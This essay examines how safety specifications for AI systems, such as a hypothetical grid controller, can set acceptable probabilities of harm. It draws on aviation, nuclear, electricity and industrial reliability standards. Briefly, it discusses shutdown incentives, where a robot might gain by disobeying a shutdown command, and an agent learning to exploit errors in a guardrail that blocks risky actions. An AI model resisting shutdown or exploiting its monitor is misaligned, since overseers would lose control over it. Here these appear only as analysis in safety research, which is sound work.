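The controller will rarely know for certain whether a home has a running ventilator. If a meter reading suggests a 2% chance, an absolute prohibition does not determine what the controller should do.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described this problem in 2006 with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop him only by shooting him, which is permissible if he means to kill them but not if he is innocent. If any chance that he is innocent rules out shooting, you can almost never act. So suppose the prohibition applies only when that chance is above 5%. If two skiers threaten separate groups, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, you may shoot each one when you consider him separately. But the chance that at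 least one is innocent is about 8%, so shooting both seems forbidden.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects to any theory that gives some reasons infinitely more weight than others. Such a theory hardly ever applies if it counts only violations that are sure to happen, and it is absurdly demanding if it counts every possible violation. If it sets a probability cutoff in between, it allows some pairs of actions individually but forbids them together.

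The same thing can happen when a verifier checks one decision at a time. Suppose the limit for each decision is a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. A hundred decisions at 1 in 20,000 would all pass, but together they carry a chance of about 1 in 200, fifty times the limit for a single decision.

Designers can avoid this by applying the limit to the whole year, as a constrained decision process can. The two shots then count as one plan, which breaks the limit. However, whether an action is allowed then depends on what the controller has already done. By December it may have used up its allowance and be unable to take an action it would have taken in January. Whatever the size of the limit, somebody must also justify counting risk over only one grid and one year, because risk adds up across grids and years as it does across hospitals.

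Another reply, that actions can be harmless separately and wrong together, is true of taking two medicines that react with each other, but it does not explain the skiers because the two shots do not affect each other. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends strict priorities differently, arguing that they can give satisfactory guidance with further tools from decision theory. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach replies that critics have failed to distinguish several kinds of theory that contain moral constraints, and proves separate possibility and impossibility results for them. The objection therefore does not refute every absolute prohibition, but anyone who writes one into a specification has to state how it treats probabilities and the period over which they add up.

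### An argument for incomplete preferences and infinite priority

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that safe AI must be able to leave some options unranked and give some goods strict priority over others. Utilities with such priorities are non-Archimedean, meaning that one good outweighs any quantity of another. Their model is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only a human knows. The robot can act, do nothing or defer to the human.

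Benavoli and colleagues argue for letting people leave options unranked. They consider a person who cares about two things, such as privacy and power, and has to choose between options that trade one for the other. She weighs them slightly differently each time, so she may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. They prove that a robot that mistakes this inconsistency for error, and has no uncertainty about her preferences, will never defer to her. If she is rational and may call the options incomparable, no other action is clearly better for the robot than deferring. They conclude that the usual way of training chatbots is fundamentally flawed because it makes people pick the better of two answers.

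This is a good reason to let people answer "I can't rank these". But in the same model, a robot that represents its uncertainty may defer even when people have to choose, so this does not show that a robot needs incomplete preferences to defer at all. Deferring also does little to help a grid controller if the blackout will start before the operator answers.

The argument for strict priority concerns shutdown. Suppose a robot receives utility for its tasks and a bonus for obeying a shutdown command. With one task, the bonus only has to exceed the most the robot could gain by disobeying. That possible gain grows with the number of tasks, so any fixed bonus eventually becomes too small. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the total is infinite whether the task results are good or bad, which leaves the robot no basis for preferring good work. Benavoli and colleagues solve both problems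 by ranking outcomes first by obedience and then by task results.

The argument is correct if the number of tasks is unlimited. But if the robot must stop for review after 1,000 tasks, and can gain at most one unit from each, a bonus of 1,001 is enough to outweigh the total gain. So "requires" in the title is too strong for systems whose possible gains have an upper limit.

Shutdown also suits strict priority unusually well, because the model allows only two values, obeying and disobeying. Ties are common, so the robot's tasks can still decide between options. If the robot had to maximise the probability of a successful shutdown, it might neglect its tasks to make the switch slightly more reliable. Benavoli and colleagues recognise this difficulty for other rules. A strict ban on killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident.

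### Specifications that a system can satisfy completely

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so they allow bounded reward functions but exclude scores without a maximum.

However, a bound alone does not relieve the pressure to optimise. Expected deaths cannot fall below zero, but no real plan reaches zero, so a controller that minimises deaths always has a reason to do more, such as renting larger batteries or taking control of the hospitals' generators. With a limit of 2 deaths per 100,000 years, it can stop once its plan meets the limit. Constraints and rulebooks with thresholds already include such a stopping point, but a weighted sum needs an added rule, for example that total weighted harm must stay below £200,000 a year. With the original weights, rotation would meet that rule despite having twice as many deaths as the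 factory plan.

Stopping at a limit also means ignoring cheap improvements. If the region could buy all the batteries for £10 a year, the factory plan would still satisfy the specification without them, even though the avoided deaths alone are worth £20 a year by the official British value. Designers could add a low-priority rule that rewards extra safety. The pressure to optimise would return, but only among plans that already meet every limit.

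## Choosing how probable a violation may be

The grid examples so far started from a given limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a long power cut at a hospital. Somebody has to choose that limit, and whether it applies per decision or per year matters as much as its size. A regulator might allow the controller a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake per decision. If the controller makes a million independent decisions a year, the chance of at least one fatal mistake in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 63%. Lowering that yearly chance to 1 in 10,000 would require a limit of about one in 10 billion per decision.

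A single program's decisions are seldom independent, because one bug can cause the same mistake many times. Suppose a controller's mistakes kill one person each and average one a year. The chance of at least one death in a given year is 63% if the mistakes are independent, but about 1% if they come in batches of 100. The controller with batched mistakes would more easily meet a limit on the chance of at least one violation, although it kills 100 people at a time.

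The number also depends on which hazards, places and periods the limit covers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), then replaced these limits with a single one of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. The total risk allowed rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new number is more than three times as high as each of the old ones. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a period of 12 months, which would suit companies' planning. But a terrorist might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and a 12-month limit would not cover that attack.

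### One person's risk and society's risk

Regulators often set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for the risk to society. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies in a year. Suppose each of the 100 patients with powered equipment at home has a one-in-a-million chance a year of dying because of the controller. That could mean one patient dies every 10,000 years on average, or all 100 die together once in a million years. Individual risk is the same in both cases, so a regulator who cares about the difference also needs a limit on societal risk, which accounts for how many people die in a single accident.

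A societal risk curve gives, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Engineers use these curves for nuclear plants and aircraft, and also call them F-N curves or Farmer's diagrams. In an October 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple asked researchers how to find out which curve the public would accept for high-stakes AI. ARIA's programme has since turned to cybersecurity, where the curve might have to count money lost or computers disabled, because few cyberattacks kill anyone directly.

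A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the system's curve to stay on or below it. A common form is

F(N) ≤ F<sub>1</sub> / N<sup>k</sup>,

where F<sub>1</sub> is the yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this limit is a straight line with a slope of −k. If k is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If k is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large accidents.

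Suppose F<sub>1</sub> is 1 in 100, and the regulator is comparing four grid controllers:

| Controller | Accidents | Average deaths per year | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 death, once in 100 years | 0.01 | Passes | Passes |
| B | 1,000 deaths, once in 100,000 years | 0.01 | Passes | Fails |
| C | 1,000 deaths, once in 50,000 years | 0.02 | Fails | Fails |
| D | Every size up to 1,000 deaths, as often as k = 1 allows | 0.075 | Passes | Fails |

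A and B kill the same number of people on average. With k = 2, B would have to be 1,000 times safer to pass, with an accident only once in 100 million years. This stricter limit could be reasonable if losing 1,000 people at once does extra damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or leaving a town unable to recover. But each victim loses as much either way, and spending money to replace B with A saves no lives on average. If the extra damage is the reason for a steep slope, designers could instead include it in the specification and set k at 1.

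The limit can also favour the more dangerous system. With k = 1, C fails and D passes, although D kills nearly four times as many people. This happens because average deaths per year equal the sum of F(N) over every N, and D's F(N) is at the limit for every N. A specification with a societal risk curve therefore needs a separate limit on average deaths.

Regulators disagree widely about how probable an accident may be. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the accepted frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

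### Where the number can come from

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed working out acceptable risk from the risks people already live with. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, driving and flying with their benefits, and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those that others impose on them. By this standard the limit for a grid controller should be strict, since customers cannot choose another grid.

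Starr also thought it matters how a harm is spread among people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) recounts that he considered one person disabled for a year worse for society than 365 people each disabled for a day. By the same reasoning, cutting off one home for 365 hours is worse than cutting off 365 homes for an hour each, although both add up to 365 home-hours.

The weakness of Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or have no alternative. People in a region that has had a blackout every ten years may never have had the chance to pay for a better grid. The method also needs historical data, which a new technology lacks.

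In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to judge what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society has already settled on risks it finds acceptable. They did agree with Starr that higher risks are acceptable in voluntary activities. But survey respondents don't have to pay for the reductions they ask for, and people who want a risk cut to a tenth may change their minds when they learn how much it would cost.

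Cost-benefit analysis weighs a technology's possible harm against its benefits. In its simplest form, W<sub>0</sub> is human welfare without a new technology, W<sub>1</sub> is welfare if the technology succeeds, and failure means extinction, with a welfare of zero. Adopting the technology raises expected welfare only if the probability of failure is below 1 − W<sub>0</sub>/W<sub>1</sub>. The highest acceptable probability is about 9% if success would make life 10% better, and about 0.3% if it would make life 0.3% better. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much better people think life could get, which safety engineers cannot measure.

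*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a much fuller calculation for AI that transforms the economy. Society should accept a one-time risk of extinction when the AI takes over only if that risk is below 0.28%, and should never accept a continuing risk that grows with consumption. Avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. These results hold when people in the model value extra wealth little compared with being alive. The calculation also allows society to risk the lives of people who would not accept that risk.

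Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators use systematic cost-benefit analysis and that most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit of scientific discoveries.

British regulators use two limits on risk. They treat a risk above the upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and a risk below the lower limit as broadly acceptable. In the nuclear industry, for example, the limits for a member of the public are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million chance of death per year. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

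ALARP would require cheap improvements even after a controller had met its risk limit. Suppose each of the 100 patients at home has a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying each year, and backup batteries would halve that chance. The batteries would prevent one death every 1,000 years on average, a benefit worth £2,000 a year at the official British value of preventing a death. The region would have to buy them if they cost £1,000 a year, but not if they cost £400,000 a year. At £10,000 a year, the answer would depend on whether a cost of five times the benefit is "grossly" disproportionate.

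Critics say the rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. Compliance is also hard to verify, because an algorithm can check whether a system includes every worthwhile measure on a list but cannot prove that nobody will think of another. Regulators would have to update the list as technology improves, so a controller that passed one year could fail the next even if its risk had not changed.

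### Proposed numbers for AI

In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

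That multiple corresponds to an extinction risk of about 0.1% a year. The heads of Anthropic and Google have put the probability of catastrophe at 25% and 10%, respectively. The period also matters when comparing these figures with Russell's ceiling. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, but comparing 10% directly with the ceiling would give a multiple of 10 million to 100 million.

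The ceiling is also less strict than it looks. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, far more than any meltdown could, yet Russell requires it to be only 10 to 100 times rarer. If the regulator in the grid example extended the k = 1 limit to eight billion deaths, it would allow extinction about once in 800 billion years, which is 800 to 8,000 times stricter than Russell's proposal. Nobody sets these limits with extinction in mind, and no world model could support a rate that low. But the comparison suggests that Russell's figure comes from a cautious analogy, not an extreme aversion to risk.

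Cost-benefit analysis gives a much higher acceptable risk. Russell's looser ceiling adds up to 1 in a million over a century, while *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept a one-off risk 2,800 times as high. Most of the gap arises because Russell chooses a ceiling consistent with how society treats nuclear power, whereas the paper weighs the risk against the wealth AI could bring.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) gives illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power or an unexpected economic shock. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied to each new model, and developers released 100 models a year, the total risk could be 1 in 1,000 a year. The looser limit for concentrated power is also a moral judgment, and people who consider dictatorship nearly as bad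 as a pandemic would reject it.

Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. He does not want scientists or companies to settle such questions. The think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation.

### What AI developers commit to

AI developers mostly set their own limits and define them by what a model can do. Under a capability threshold, a developer must add safeguards once a model has a certain ability, such as giving a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, it might require that a new model raise the chance of a successful attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points.

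Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds because risk thresholds concern the harm itself. Setting them in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

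Two years later, developers had mostly followed only the last part of this advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, counted at least 12 companies with published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored such frameworks on whether they express the risk they tolerate as a probability. One framework that referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" scored 0% both for a fully numerical limit and for one that combines described scenarios with probabilities. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that the industry's criteria for acceptable risk are still most often capability thresholds.

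Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Choosing a baseline poses the same problem as choosing a reference action for the grid. If a company compares its model with a world in which competitors have already released similar ones, almost any release adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

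European rules leave developers the same freedom. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. These criteria are normally tiers of capability. Developers may add estimates of risk, but the code does not set a maximum probability. It also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, does not define the term. After a workshop with 22 experts, they concluded that there is no consensus on what it means.

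Some researchers are trying to make numerical limits usable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes setting them with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. A network for a cyberattack might start with the attacker's skill and the AI model's help and end with the damage. This makes the risk estimate easier to check, but someone must still decide how much damage is too much. The paper describes the lack of agreed criteria as a persistent challenge.

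Guaranteed-safe AI could use a risk threshold directly, since its verifier produces a bound on a probability. This works only where engineers can describe the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can do this for nuclear plants and aircraft but not for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.

### What the public says it will tolerate

A 2025 survey asked 933 Australians how much risk from AI they would accept. Noetel (2026), the survey's lead author, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Of the respondents, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority by 50 years, to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years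 of life.

The answer about aviation is the hardest to turn into a limit. Noetel gives the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year worldwide. If a billion people each used an AI assistant once a day, a limit of 1 in 30 million per use would allow about 12,000 deaths a year, 80 times as many as aviation causes. The "4,000 times" in his title seems to be based on deaths per year, since he compares the risk of AI to five airliners crashing every day, which would kill roughly 600,000 people a year. People who want AI to be as safe as flying may not have either risk per use or deaths per year in mind.

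The questions about delay are more informative because respondents had to weigh lower risk against a longer wait. But moving from 5% to 0.5% is a very large improvement, and support for it does not show whether people would wait another ten years to get from 0.5% to 0.05%. The refusal of a 1% risk is compatible with both the 0.28% from the economic calculation and Russell's far lower ceiling. So the survey is good evidence that many Australians would reject the risks AI company leaders talk about, but a regulator cannot use it to choose among the stricter limits.

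### A threshold that blocks actions

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system could apply an agreed limit on the probability of harm while running. A guardrail estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C.

The true probability of harm is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, all consistent with the data. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outvote the one member who is right about a danger. If it always uses the most alarming estimate, it will be safe, but a single far-fetched theory can block every action.

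Bengio and colleagues use the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the plausible theories. The guardrail ranks theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least α times the combined probability of the theory and all those ranked above it. Let P\* be the prior probability that the designers assigned to the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δP\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. As long as it stays in the set, the highest estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

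The choice of α can decide whether an action is allowed even when everyone agrees on C. Suppose the grid controller wants to reconnect a damaged line, and C is 1%. Three theories about the damage have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance of a fatal accident under each is 0.01%, 0.02% and 5%. With α = 0.2, the guardrail drops the third theory, because 10% is less than 0.2 × 100%. The highest remaining estimate is 0.02%, so the controller may reconnect the line. With α = 0.05, the third theory stays and the guardrail blocks the action, unless somebody raises C to 5% or more. A guardrail that used the weighted average of the three estimates, about 0.5%, would allow the action.

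Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. Each of the 10,000 games lasted up to 25 turns. A guardrail that knew the true theory prevented nearly all explosions when C was low enough, but at C = 10% there were many. If every action carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion during a 25-turn game would be 93%. To keep the risk for a whole game at 10%, C would have to be about 0.4%.

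Raising C allows more actions and, up to a point, more reward. With C at 10% and α near 1, explosions ended so many games early that the reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything even at higher values of C, so the agent was safe but earned little.

The proof requires a very small α. Because the agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires α below about 1 in 20,000, which is probably in the range where the agent can do almost nothing. Larger values worked better on average than the proof guarantees, but with them the estimated danger was usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the problems still to solve. Another is that a real system would estimate the bound with a neural network, whose errors the agent might learn to exploit.

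People therefore have two probabilities to choose, C and δ. If δ is 5%, lowering C from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million makes each permitted action look safer, but the bound still has up to a 5% chance of failing. The proof also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. If it is not, the guarantee does not hold, whatever the value of C.

### When the world model is wrong

The same problem affects every guarantee that depends on a world model. If the model's chance of error per step, ε, is 0.0001, a guarantee for n = 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of holding in the real world, by the formula (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup> from the first section.

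If p is the highest probability of a violation that the verifier allows within the model, the real probability is at most p plus the chance that the model fails, 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 steps this gives:

| Threshold in the model, p | Ceiling on real risk if ε = 0.0001 | Ceiling on real risk if ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 1.0% |

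Tightening the threshold from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million lowers the ceiling by only a tenth of a percentage point, while making the model ten times more reliable lowers it by about 8.5 points. A regulator who demands the stricter threshold from a controller with the less reliable model therefore gets almost no extra protection.

The ceiling is the worst case, in which every error in the model leads to a violation. If only 1 error in 100 does, the risk from model error falls from 9.5% to about 0.1%. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would then be worth having, but a threshold of 1 in a million would still add little.

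Engineers also need evidence for ε. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need to test it on about 30,000 independent steps and find no errors. At one step an hour, that takes almost three and a half years. Showing an error rate below 1 in a billion would take more than 300,000 years, and the result would be valid only if the grid stayed the same throughout.

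## Borrowing reliability standards from other industries

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and power supplies have already set limits on how often failures may occur. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft, nuclear plants or medical devices should meet standards at least as strict. The easiest approach would be to copy an existing limit into the safety specification. Whether this works depends on how regulators chose the limit and what it measures.

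### One in a billion flight hours

The US rules for large aircraft require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which in numbers means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the number goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority reasoned in three steps:

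1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

Only the accident rate in step 1 could come from accident records. The FAA describes the 10% as a rough estimate, and *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on the same rule, says the figure of 100 is assumed "arbitrarily". The accident rate is also uncertain. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* puts it at roughly four per million hours in the 1970s. If that is right, limiting systems accidents to one per 10 million hours was a fourfold improvement. On the FAA's account, the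 limit only kept new aircraft from being worse than existing ones. The same number can therefore reflect two different judgments about how safe new aircraft should be.

The arbitrary figure of 100 failure conditions matters most for AI. If a system had 10,000 catastrophic failure conditions and each just met the limit, it would have one catastrophe per 100,000 hours, a hundred times the Concorde target. Nobody can list all the failure conditions of a general-purpose assistant, so nobody could calculate the total risk the limit allows.

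The total risk also depends on the size of the fleet. The FAA uses "extremely improbable" for a condition that it does not expect to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 aircraft of a type each fly 60,000 hours, a single condition at the limit has a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and 100 such conditions would cause 30 accidents on average.

The FAA does not treat its one-in-a-billion limit as a goal for the accident rate, and meeting the limit is not enough for approval. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculated probability alone. The FAA may, however, accept a result up to three times higher as being "on the order of" the limit, so a verifier that enforced exactly one in a billion would reject designs that an FAA engineer might approve.

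Aircraft must also be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A grid controller consisting of one neural network with no backup would break this rule even if the network were extremely reliable. The backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend would help, unless both controllers relied on the same faulty sensor or the same flawed world model.

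In some areas the FAA sets no numerical standards. It exempts certain emergency exits and emergency lighting from the probability rules because evacuation scenarios vary too much to be defined, and requires particular design features instead. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors, so an AI system that took over a pilot's job would have no official human error rate to beat.

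If the grid specification used the aviation limit, its strictness would depend on how failures are counted. For a controller that runs all year, one in a billion per hour is about 1 in 114,000 per year, eleven times stricter than the hospital rule's 1 in 10,000. But the allowance for all 100 failure conditions together is about 1 in 1,100 per year, nearly nine times looser than the hospital rule. Somebody would have to decide whether a long power cut at a hospital is one failure condition among many or the whole category. They would also have to accept that the FAA puts any accident with two or more deaths in the same class, so a crash that kills 500 people has the same limit as one that kills two, whereas a societal risk curve would set different limits for the two.

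### A thousandth of the risks people already face

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with the people who live near a reactor. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it spent several years working out how safe a plant should be, a process described in NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1986 it adopted the principle that a plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and expressed this in two numerical goals:

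- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Later guidance for new reactors turns these percentages into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

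The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected people living near a plant to have no special concern about a risk that small. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. The figure is partly a judgment about what would worry people, and a different commission could have chosen another.

Because the goals are percentages, they also depend on dangers unrelated to reactors. If drug overdoses doubled the number of accidental deaths in the United States, a reactor could become twice as likely to kill people living nearby and still meet the first goal. The cancer goal also depends on the area over which the risk is averaged. In 1983 the NRC planned to average it over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom would receive little radiation. It later reduced the distance to ten miles, which made the goal stricter without changing the 0.1%.

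Engineers more often use another figure, a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor-year of severe core damage. With 100 reactors, that allows an average of one such accident per century. The figure is older than the health goals, although it looks like a consequence of them. The NRC's advisory committee proposed it in 1980. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, reached the same number in 1981 by asking that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island happen only once every few decades across all the reactors it expected. The NRC included the figure in its 1982 and 1983 drafts, left it out of the final goals, and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The advisory committee judged only afterwards that the figure, combined with a limit on containment failures, was an adequate substitute for the health goals.

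The 1986 policy also proposed a third limit, that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be below 1 in a million per year, but it didn't define a large release. NRC staff tried to find a definition and concluded in 1993 that any they chose would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The Commission let them stop. Writers of AI specifications could easily make the same mistake by setting a probability for a harm like "loss of control" before defining it.

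The goals also leave out harms that the NRC found hard to measure. The 1983 version excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The NRC never set a goal for land contamination, although after Chernobyl its staff called it a potentially major social impact. In 2000 the staff recommended against a numerical goal because their tools for predicting contamination were too weak. After the Fukushima accident, the Commission chose to improve its cost-benefit guidance instead. An accident that made a district uninhabitable could therefore count for little under the health goals if everyone escaped in time.

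A new licensing framework, Part 53, makes the American numbers even less fixed. It took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional route for new plants, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Applicants must use risk measures that the regulator finds acceptable, but they can propose their own. One commenter asked for specific numbers, and another wanted the health goals written into the rule. NRC (2026) declined both requests and replied that the 0.1% goals are one acceptable approach among others. This resembles the "some permissible set" in the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI, except that a public regulator must approve each applicant's choice.

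### Three hours a year without enough power

Electricity planners accept much more frequent failures. Many in North America follow the "one day in ten years" rule, which requires enough generating capacity that demand exceeds supply on no more than one day per decade on average. Planners usually count any day with a shortage, however brief. But some have read the rule as 24 hours of shortage per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, that reading allows eight shortages per decade instead of one.

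Britain's electricity reliability standard is three hours a year of "loss of load expectation", the average time supply would fall short of demand. Because this is an average, a single year may be much worse, as Frontier Economics' *The case for changing the GB Electricity Reliability Standard* explains. The government kept the standard when it set the terms of its latest capacity auctions in July 2026, according to CMS's *Capacity Market reset*.

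The three-hour standard came from an explicit trade-off. In 2013 the British government estimated that an extra megawatt of capacity cost about £47,000 a year and that customers valued a megawatt-hour of lost supply at about £17,000. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.8 hours, so an extra megawatt prevents more loss than it costs only if shortages total more than 2.8 hours a year. This standard is easier to criticise than the aviation limit because anyone who disputes it can point to the price they think is wrong.

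Using a single value for lost supply is open to an obvious objection. National Grid notes that existing supply standards assume customers place broadly the same value on avoiding interruptions. A patient whose ventilator would stop values this far more than a household that would have to reset its clocks.

British practice also differs from the official standard. For the winter of 2025–26, the system operator, NESO, expected less than 0.1 hours of shortage (*Winter Outlook 2025–26*), which is less than a thirtieth of the three hours the standard allows. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government, thinks the way officials set capacity targets in practice may reflect a different appetite for risk, and wants the government to review the standard. A designer who copied the three-hour figure into an AI controller would have a legal basis for it, but might give customers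 much worse service than they are used to.

For the regional grid, neither standard could replace the hospital rule. Both cover only whether there is enough generating capacity, leaving out failed lines, mistakes by the controller, and which customers lose power in a shortage. But they do affect how hard the hospital rule is to meet. With one shortage per decade, the controller could cut off a hospital for over 30 minutes in at most 1 in 1,000 shortages. If Britain's three hours came as a single shortage every year, the limit would be 1 in 10,000.

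### Safety integrity levels

Factories and carmakers use standards that grade safety functions by how dependable they must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure rate of up to 1 in 100,000 per hour, and each higher level allows a tenth of the rate below it, down to 1 in 100 million at SIL 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels instead limit the probability that it fails when needed.

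Engineers find the level by working backwards from the risk they will tolerate. Suppose the grid has a shortage every five years, any failure by the controller during a shortage cuts off a hospital, and the limit is still 1 in 10,000 per year. The controller may then fail in at most 1 in 2,000 shortages, which corresponds to SIL 3. IEC 61508 does not supply a universal figure for tolerable risk, so anyone copying the standard would still have to choose one, which is the hardest part.

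ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles. Instead of using a tolerable frequency, it rates each hazard on how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no special level if the hazard is minor. A hazard that could kill someone in everyday driving gets level B if nearly every driver could avoid the harm. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the same hazard gets level D. An AI system that replaces a human can therefore need a stricter standard even if the rest of the car stays the same.

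Both standards give numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. They treat software differently because it doesn't wear out; it fails when a mistake in the program is triggered, which happens whenever the right conditions arise. For software, the standards prescribe more rigorous design, review and testing at higher levels, but don't translate this work into a failure rate. Similarly, in aviation, the FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers instead follow development procedures whose rigour depends on how severe a failure would be.

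Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which classify models by how dangerous their capabilities are, can be understood as a framework similar to safety integrity levels (SILs). The comparison is loose, because a SIL specifies how much a safety function must reduce a known risk, whereas an AI Safety Level describes the danger itself. A verifier who knows that a model could help someone build a weapon still doesn't know how often its safeguards can be allowed to fail.

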